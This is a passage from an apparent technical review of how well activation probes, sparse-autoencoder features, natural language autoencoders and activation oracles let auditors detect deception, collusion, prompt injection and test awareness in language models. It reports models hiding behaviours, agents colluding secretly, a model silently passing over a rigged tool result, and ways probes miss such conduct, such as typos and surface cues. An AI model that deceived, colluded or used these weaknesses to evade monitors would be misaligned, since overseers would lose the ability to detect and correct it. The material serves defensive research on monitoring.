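Evidence is mixed on how much a probe on sparse autoencoder features can detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares these probes with probes on raw activations across many classification tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features show when a question can't be answered from the supplied text. Tillman and Mossing studied content moderation, wrong answers and film reviews, and Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* covers personal information in messages to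 the company's AI agent.

| Study | What the feature probe read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 features at the last token, 113 datasets | No consistent gain over ordinary probes |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Mostly single features at the last token | Accuracy about 0.8 against 0.9 for a linear probe on similar data; both unreliable on other data |
| Tillman and Mossing | Each feature's highest value across the text | Better than probes on raw activations |
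| Goodfire | Features at every token | Better recall after training on synthetic data and testing on real data |

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding feature probes to the options changed the selected method in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers then made training harder by using as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the labels. Feature probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, feature probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

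Pooling may explain part of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing took the highest value of each feature over the whole text, which can catch a brief mention of violence that the last token reflects only faintly. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes that read several tokens, features looked promising at first, but simpler methods without an autoencoder did about as well. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading more tokens rather than from using features.

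Goodfire offers other explanations for its results. Real messages differed a lot from the synthetic training data, many were in Japanese, and the probe had to classify each token instead of a whole text. The autoencoder also had only 8 features for each entry of the activation, while earlier work mostly used 32. On English data alone, the raw probes did at least as well as the feature probes. Goodfire sells such tools, which could bias its account, although Rakuten did put the feature probes into use. Goodfire also cites earlier studies, including Apollo Research's work on deception, in which feature probes carried over less well to new data.

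A more accurate probe can still produce a score that is hard to explain. Goodfire's best feature probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so its score does not split into a sum of feature contributions the way a linear score does. The company reports that early checks found the features very interpretable, but it does not publish those results.

Verbal descriptions of features can still help a developer find a probe's faults. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank, by relevance, the eight features used by a probe for the phrase "living room". The lowest-ranked feature was described as responding to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUROC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. They report a rise of 0.077 in a third task but conclude that the probe needed all eight features, so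 the AUROC probably fell by that amount.

### Following the signal through the layers

Features at the probe's layer show what the probe reads, but not how the model computed it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the score back through earlier layers. They replaced one of the two main parts of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates that part's output using sparse features. Because the remaining paths are linear, they could calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and graph the results. Researchers usually build such graphs to explain why a model chose its next token, but this one ends at the probe's score.

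They studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. To test whether the graphs showed real causes, they switched off features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. For Gemma, two of the probes gave these results:

| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Next tokens changed |
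|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the model could lose most of the signal that the probe uses without changing the next token, so explaining the model's output would not have explained the probe's score well. Whether the readable features behind a score also drive behaviour is a separate question. For truthfulness, the score and the output were less separate, and switching off the probe's features changed a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama, the same intervention had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so the graph had not identified what produced it.

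The features show what some of these probes rely on. Two features in the first layer accounted for much of the toxicity signal. One responded to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, the other to strong swear words and slurs. These are plausible signs of toxicity, but they also suggest that the probe depends heavily on vocabulary. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to have detected the subject rather than the opinion. One feature of the truthfulness probe responded to place names, which are useful in a dataset with false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin" but could be misleading elsewhere.

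An auditor could use such a trace to discount an alarm. If a deception probe had scored a travel itinerary highly because of its place names, the trace would show that. However, none of the four probes detected deception, and tracing cannot show a feature that the transcoder missed or merged with another. The toxicity result is encouraging because switching the features off confirmed part of the trace. An auditor who has only the graph has weaker evidence.

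### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Features limit an explanation to a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a model to write a description of each activation. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the two:

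L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. Nobody knows what the activation means, so it helps that this method doesn't require anyone to label it.

Training started with examples, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions and received a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original activations, while the reconstructor trained on the same descriptions.

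Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction explained. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. Training also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its original style, but the quality of its writing still declined.

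Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a case close to what an auditor of a deception probe would face. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Verbal descriptions mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive. A separate trace through sparse features partly supported this account by showing that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool. A token score alone would not have been enough to tell whether the model had registered a mismatch or planned to deceive.

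### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a monitor that reads only the text misses recognition they don't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the description of the activation at each token. If any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test, they counted the transcript as test-aware.

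Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives these rates:

| Transcripts | Share counted as test-aware |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an opportunity for destructive actions | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude's website | Under 1% |

The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-action transcripts. In ten of 16 evaluations, the rate of test suspicion inferred from the verbal descriptions exceeded 5%. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

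Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of what the model actually represented, so they changed the conditions and checked whether the rate moved as expected. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The rate fell or stayed the same in every one, though several drops were small enough to be noise.

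The differences between the percentages are more meaningful than the percentages themselves. As with repeated probe readings, false alarms add up over the 50 descriptions. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false mention, 22% of transcripts would count as test-aware. The low rate on real conversations makes such frequent errors unlikely there, but they may be more common on benchmark problems. The grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness, although recognising a familiar format is not quite the same as treating the present conversation as a test.

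The method can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states in its reply. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote about a possible test more often than the descriptions indicated one. The researchers attribute this to reading only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

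Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take less computation. But the question could lead the model to conclusions it had not drawn while replying, and the method only works if the model answers honestly. A verbaliser sees one activation at a time, so it should be less able to draw new conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that linear probes might also meet these requirements, so test awareness alone does not show that verbal descriptions are needed.

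### Why a fluent description can be wrong

The reward depends on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation, and a false statement can help with that. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong Korean king may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

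The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can add plausible details that are missing from the information it receives. One description of a short poem about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the poem. An auditor can easily catch an invented quotation by searching the text for it. But if a description of an agent's activation reads "the payment failed and the assistant is hiding this", the auditor can check the record to see whether the payment failed, but nothing there confirms that the assistant is hiding it.

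Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They measured this for claims about the input text. It is unknown whether the same holds for claims about a model's reasoning, which an auditor would most want to rely on.

A true description can still miss what the probe measured, for the same reason an accurate sparse autoencoder can. If the explained variance is 0.7, the probe may be reading part of the remaining 30%. One check would be to rescale the reconstructed activation to the original length, which the autoencoder discards, and run the probe on it. If h scores 3 and the reconstruction scores 0.2, the description has left out most of what produced the score. A similar score would be better evidence for the description, though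 it wouldn't show that every sentence in it was true. This check requires an autoencoder that covers the same layer as the probe.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that Claude would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activation. This supports the claim that the descriptions captured something the model was using. However, the effect was fragile because small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it on the public version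 of the model.

The computation needed to generate these descriptions limits where an auditor can use them. Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation at one layer would produce about 500,000 tokens of explanation. Describing only the ten highest-scoring tokens in a conversation that raised an alarm would produce about 5,000, which is feasible, but the cause of the alarm may lie elsewhere in the text, as in the earlier brakes example.

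### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a chosen question about activations instead of writing a general description of them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as part of their input. The system rescales each activation to the size of the vector already at a placeholder token, then adds it to that vector. In about a million training examples, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden system prompts, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, or predict the words before or after the activations.

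The oracles could recover some information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one difficult test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method of reading activations. In another difficult test, which involved hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often guessed.

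The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If an auditor asks "Is the assistant hiding a failed payment?", an oracle may give a plausible reply about the payment even if the activation contains nothing about it. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard an unprompted mention as stronger evidence. When they trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed evaluation scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. An auditor could ask the same question about activations from similar harmless conversations. If the oracle also answers "yes" for those, its original "yes" is weak evidence.

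*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the usual training data and in the task of predicting nearby words. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the monitored model, activations from several layers and tokens, and a stronger signal at the placeholder. According to the paper, these changes partly address the problems.

### Whether the tools help an investigator

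An explanation is useful to an auditor if it leads to better decisions, and even accurate tools do not always do this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool or set of tools. It then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

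| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with a second model generating varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, with a second model generating varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, with activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use activations. Sparse-autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Access to internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents and had weaker training against confession. It made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

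Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces accurate evidence when tested separately but does not improve the agent's investigation. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. Other times it could not separate the useful output from the noise, or it saw relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. A probe's auditor has an easier task at the start, with only one conversation and one named suspicion to examine, but could still struggle with a list of 64 features or a page of partly false descriptions.

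Anthropic's auditing test gave a more favourable result. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find this motive without access to the target's training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from autoencoders at a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them.

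The investigators in both tests were language models, and people may use the same evidence differently. People have used it well in some cases, including that of the Russian replies. Anthropic's researchers read in the descriptions that the model seemed to treat the user as a Russian speaker, so they suspected faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers in the original languages.

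In at least one controlled study, human auditors investigated a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues ran it in 2025 with four teams of researchers, three of which found the objective, and Anthropic later reused their auditing game. The successful teams could combine several techniques, including searching the training data, so the result does not show how much any one explanation helped. The teams also investigated a whole model, whereas an auditor of probe alarms has to judge individual conversations. To measure how much explanations help with that task, researchers would have to give auditors the same alarms with and without feature lists or descriptions, and compare how often they reached the right decision.

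## Testing whether a probe detects what its name says

A list of features or a verbal description can be accurate and still mislead an auditor if the probe has the wrong name. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If every deceptive example also contains an order to deceive, a probe that detects the order will do as well on similar test data as one that detects deception. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built concept probes that relied on such coincidences, and these probes were almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

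Take a "deception" alarm about an agent whose prompt told it to hide a failed payment. The probe could have responded to at least four things:

| What the probe may detect | A comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Wording or topic | A shop's help page about failed payments |
| The instruction | An agent that receives the same order and refuses |
| The situation | An agent without the order whose payment also fails, and who reports it |
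| The behaviour | Several agents with the same prompt, only some of which lie |

According to Mohsin and Rahman, an AUROC from such a comparison is evidence about a property only if the two groups differ in nothing but that property and what the agents write because of it.

### Wording and topic

A quick first check is to measure how well a classifier does without using the model at all. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies this check to probes for prompt injection, an attack that plants an instruction in text an agent will read, such as a web page. The classifier used seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC on the standard test was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. In AgentDojo, the benchmark behind this test, injections appear at predictable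 points and usually make a tool's output longer.

The paper then compares each attack with a clean twin (the same conversation without the injected text) and with a look-alike that contains other added text of similar length. The seven numbers reached only 0.59 to 0.75 in these comparisons. The probes still ranked attacks above their clean twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. So the probes had learned something about injections, but the near-perfect score on the standard test was not evidence that they had.

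The wording of a test case can also reveal its label. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested a probe on descriptions of cases that did or did not break a regulation, in 20 domains. Some descriptions stated the outcome, such as a fine of 725,000 euros, so the researchers removed that field before testing. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.952, but a direction fitted to separate positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914 on the same cases. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe should reliably beat the best of several such baselines in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and it did so in 11. Much of the probe's score could therefore come from how bad a case sounds.

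The same audit found that a model that only counts words could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks, so those four can't show what a probe adds. The probe had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained it on other kinds of data and tested it on the compliance cases, scoring 0.783 against 0.523 for word counts. But the two methods tied at an average of 0.728 across all 11 datasets held out this way.

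Another approach is to remove the words that give the behaviour away and run the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out such tokens, including those of the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Removing any long passage can change a score, so a useful control is to remove neutral passages of the same length and compare the two drops.

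*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger effect for probes that detect malicious prompts. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had merely lost its signal would score 0.5, so the removal must have shifted the scores systematically. The paper's other test avoids this problem by using harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent.

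Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, so a probe meant to detect whether a model recognises a test may only detect the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separates test recognition from layout with a two-by-two set of prompts and with rewritten versions. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured benchmark format and did not generalise to free-form prompts in any style.

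### Spelling and style

If a probe detects intent, typing errors should hardly change its scores. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B by making about three small edits to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop. A language model judged that 94.6% of the edited messages kept their intent. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

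A typo changes the direction of the activation at its own token by 43° to 56°. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of this effect remains. The probe read only the last token of the message, which was close to several of the edits. Probes that average over more tokens coped well with these edits, but not always with typos in every second word:

| Probe | Change in recall, edits mostly near the end | Change in recall, typos in every second word |
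|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 points | −4.5 points |
| Small neural network on each token, mean over the message | −0.3 points | −16.8 points |

David and colleagues repaired the last-token probe by adding a short fixed text after the message, in a separate copy that the user never sees, and running the probe at the end of that text. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points, while training the probe on messages with typos reduced it only to 3.7 points.

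New data sources were a bigger problem than typos. On datasets left out of training, the AUROC of five probe designs was between 0.81 and 0.92 before the researchers added any typos. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that adding four writing styles to the training data was enough for deception probes to work on styles they had not seen. Accuracy can also fall when someone optimises a model or an input against the probe.

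### The instruction

Many deception probes are designed to learn from instructions. Those of Natarajan and colleagues, for example, can use only the effect of an instruction to be honest or deceptive. That effect may be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* concludes that its probes detected the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model then deceived successfully.

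Mohsin and Rahman tested this for collusion. In their main experiment, three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and then vote for either a fair option or a "target". Colluders get a private brief that tells them to steer the vote towards the target without being noticed. An earlier benchmark, NARCBench, had compared colluders only with agents who had no such brief, and its probe separated the two groups almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman added "decliners", who get the same brief plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along. A probe trained in the NARCBench way did no better than chance at separating colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46).

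The researchers then trained a second probe with decliners and other look-alikes among the harmless examples. Its AUROC for colluders against decliners was 1.00, but it could have reached that score by detecting the extra sentence. When the researchers removed the brief and the private messages from the context and rescored the same replies, the AUROC fell to 0.61. With the brief in place and a false positive rate of 1%, the probe also flagged 59% of cases in which the colluders never acted on the brief.

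The low score without the brief may exaggerate the problem, because the probe had not been trained on any colluder's reply in such a context. The drop was also smaller in other tests, where the AUROC without the brief was 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The instruction still supplied much of the signal in every case.

A developer can also train separate probes to detect whether a model has received an instruction and whether it will follow it. *BASIS* (2026) does this for prompt injection, using measurements of how a model divides its attention. One probe detects whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether it will compromise the reply. Across six models, this method kept detection nearly perfect while substantially reducing refusals of inputs whose injections would have failed. The distinction matters to an auditor because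 an injection the agent is about to follow needs a different response from one that is only present.

### The situation

A compliance detector should compare a case with a rule, but the probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* showed the same rule blindness as the guard models mentioned earlier. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule or one from another domain. With the rule but no case, it was 0.563. These results suggest that the probe detects whether a case sounds like a violation, but they do not prove it, because the cases in this dataset might contain enough information to give the right answer without the rule.

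The researchers therefore built a benchmark in which it does not. Each of its 200 groups combines two rules with two cases, as in this invented example:

| | Company keeps the data for 400 days | Company deletes the data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each group combines two rules with two cases. Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so a detector can't work out the answer from the rule or the case alone. A detector that guesses at random gets all four combinations right in 6.25% of groups.

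| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, three models | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this benchmark | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard, which receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language model, one-word answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The last row comes from a sample of about 40 groups and took more computation than the others, so it mainly shows that the task is solvable. The result for Latent Policy Guard is the most worrying for an auditor, because this guard model's correct citations were almost no evidence that it had applied the rule. In a separate test, it cited the position of the governing clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that clause with its permissive counterpart, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

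A probe can also recognise a dangerous situation without predicting what the model will do in it. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, report three attempts to predict harmful text or tool use before it happens:

- **A fine-tuned coding model.** One direction separated the activations of a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from those of the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet it never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text.
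- **Unsafe openings.** On Llama-3.1-8B, activations identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another brought no benefit in five of six combinations.
- **Emotions before blackmail.** On Gemma-3-27B, the researchers measured directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. They used a pair of scenarios with the same beginning, and the activations were indistinguishable until the first word that differed.

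The last observation was almost inevitable, since a model computes its activations from the text so far. It still rules out the idea that the activations held a decision before the text that led to it. The first two results are more damaging, because those probes scored almost perfectly on something other than the behaviour in question.

Timing can cause the opposite problem. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detects nothing before it. A probe tested after the vote can score highly by detecting only the outcome.

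### The behaviour itself

To isolate the agents' own choices, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion brief and added that "whether you go along is your decision". Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Since all of them had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate joiners from refusers cannot rely on the instruction. The table compares this probe with the one trained on instructed agents (the version with decliners among its harmless examples). All figures except those in the last row are AUROCs.

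| Test | Trained on instructed agents | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same replies without the brief and private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers, joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents fine-tuned to collude, against agents fine-tuned on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Recall before the vote, at 1% false positives | 86% | 45% |

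The free-choice probe is better at separating agents who had the same instruction, which suggests that activations carry information about the decision, but it is much weaker as an alarm. Its recall was 45% with extra harmless examples in training and 19% without them. Using more joiners made little difference. Its name is also not quite accurate, because its worst false alarms came from agents who had agreed in private to coordinate honestly. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it detects private agreement more than secret intent.

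The fourth row is the most surprising. The researchers fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies, so the goal was in the weights and no prompt mentioned collusion. If the first probe detected only instructions, it should have found nothing. But at the threshold from the main experiment, it flagged every group with fine-tuned colluders, along with 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with fine-tuned colluders. The researchers suggest that the first probe detects an active goal the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They acknowledge that it could instead be detecting some trace of the colluders' style left by fine-tuning.

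Other evidence on behaviour that models were not instructed to show is mixed. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues in which probes trained on general contrast data were close to chance (0.50 to 0.57) on a behaviour trained into the weights. But *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a model that had learned to answer harmful requests with deliberately false information, and found that deception probes still separated its deceptive replies from honest ones when no system prompt asked for deception. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe was at chance on collusion that had emerged between agents in another group's experiment, while a classifier that counts words reached 0.89 because those agents colluded openly.

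### What activations can add to the text

It may seem that a probe could find something in a model that no reader of the text could. Gao gives a short argument against this. Let O be everything the model received and wrote up to some point, A the activation at that point, and Y whether the case is harmful. A fixed model computes A from O, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much someone who already knows O would learn about Y from A. It is zero because any alarm rule based on the activation can be restated as a rule about the text, by running the model on the text and then applying the probe. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

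Real monitors, however, are far from the best possible. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work that someone who is given the factors can skip. Similarly, a language model may have already done most of the work of interpreting a conversation, leaving a small probe with an easy task. At a false positive rate of 1% in Mohsin and Rahman's study, the probe caught 86% of collusion attempts, while a classifier that counted words in the agents' full prompts caught 49%. Both had access to the brief, but the probe could detect it in new wordings.

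This argument is more convincing for a simple probe than a complex one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) relays the advice to judge a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. If the probe has to be a large network to extract the answer from the activations, it may be computing the answer itself.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each level of access to a model helps detect its lies, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained small networks on the reply text, then added the model's word probabilities, then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Only the first hidden layer they added was crucial. For kinds of lies absent from the training data, adding more layers did not always help, but using a larger probe did.

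The case for probes is stronger when the monitor lacks access to part of the input. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's classifier, which was given the option every agent had publicly supported in each round, caught 5% of all attempts, while the probe caught 86%. The probe's large practical advantage comes mostly from access to the brief. The sabotage results of Hollinsworth and colleagues call for the same caution, because the text monitors were not given the order to sabotage. An operator who has the agents' prompts can read such an instruction directly, so a probe is more useful if an attacker has planted the instruction somewhere the monitor does not check.

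The argument also assumes that the model is fixed. Two models with different training can produce different activations from identical text, so activations can hold information about a goal that fine-tuning put into the weights even when the transcript doesn't reveal it. This applies to the fine-tuned colluders and to models that deny having a hidden goal.

### Reading and causing

A probe can detect a property accurately even if the model makes no use of the probe direction. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction u (of length 1), and steering adds to it:

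ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u

steering: h′ = h + αu

For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). If ablation makes a behaviour rarer, the model was relying on that direction to some extent. If steering produces the behaviour, the direction is enough to cause it in that setting. Both results need to be compared with those from other directions, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

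Mohsin and Rahman ablated the direction of their instruction-trained probe in colluding agents, and the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. When they ablated a random direction instead, the rate was 43%. But steering agents that had declined to collude along the probe direction did not make them collude, even when the steering was strong enough to garble their text. So the model uses this direction when it colludes, but the direction is not enough to cause collusion. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* also used steering tests, and reports that its deception probes rely on mechanisms involved in producing dishonest answers.

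A random direction can be too weak a comparison. When Fomin and colleagues steered Gemma with emotion directions in the blackmail scenario, the effects looked less specific when compared with those of other learned directions, such as those for cats, weather and sports. Steering with "desperation" might therefore change a model's behaviour without showing that desperation is involved.

Even if a direction affects behaviour, the features that best match it may not be the ones responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Then they divided the probe direction into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated 16 at a time:

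| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the score, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features that rank high for both the probe and the model's answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the model's answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
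| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the fourth row have the largest values of w·d. Removing them changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. Some of these features may rarely be active, so an explanation for an auditor should rank features by their full contribution, f(w·d). Ranking by w·d alone can put features at the top that contributed little to the score in the case being explained.

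Tiwari and colleagues also found that feature rankings can be unstable. They trained logistic-regression probes on the same task with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% every time, but the overlap between a probe's top 30 features and those of the unpenalised probe ranged from 0.62 down to 0.07, where 1 means identical lists. An auditor could get very different explanations from two similarly accurate probes.

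These experiments do not show that the features implement deception. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and made the answers slightly less accurate. This suggests the model had become more inclined to say "false" rather than more honest. The study also covers mainly one model, one layer and one task. Further training can also change these results. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's observation that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later training of Claude Mythos.

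### Which test supports which claim

An alarm does not need a causal direction to be useful, and a probe that fails one of these tests may still be useful under a narrower name. A probe that cannot tell colluders from decliners can carry the label "received an instruction to collude". Gao warns against the reverse, which is renaming the target after the experiment in order to claim more. A developer could run the tests in this order:

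1. Test the probe on new data sources and wordings. If it still separates the two classes, the activations contain something that goes with the label.
2. Compare it with baselines that never use the model, such as length, position, word counts and sentiment. A clear advantage supports the claim that the probe detects more than these surface cues.
3. Use clean twins, look-alikes and harmless texts with the same vocabulary, then vary spelling and style. If the results hold, the probe responds to the content and not just to words that usually accompany it.
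4. Include agents who receive the instruction and refuse it, and repeat the test with the instruction removed. Success in both supports the claim that the probe detects more than the instruction.
5. Keep the prompt the same and compare agents who behaved differently. For a compliance probe, cross the rules with the cases. Names such as "collusion" or "violation" need at least this much support.
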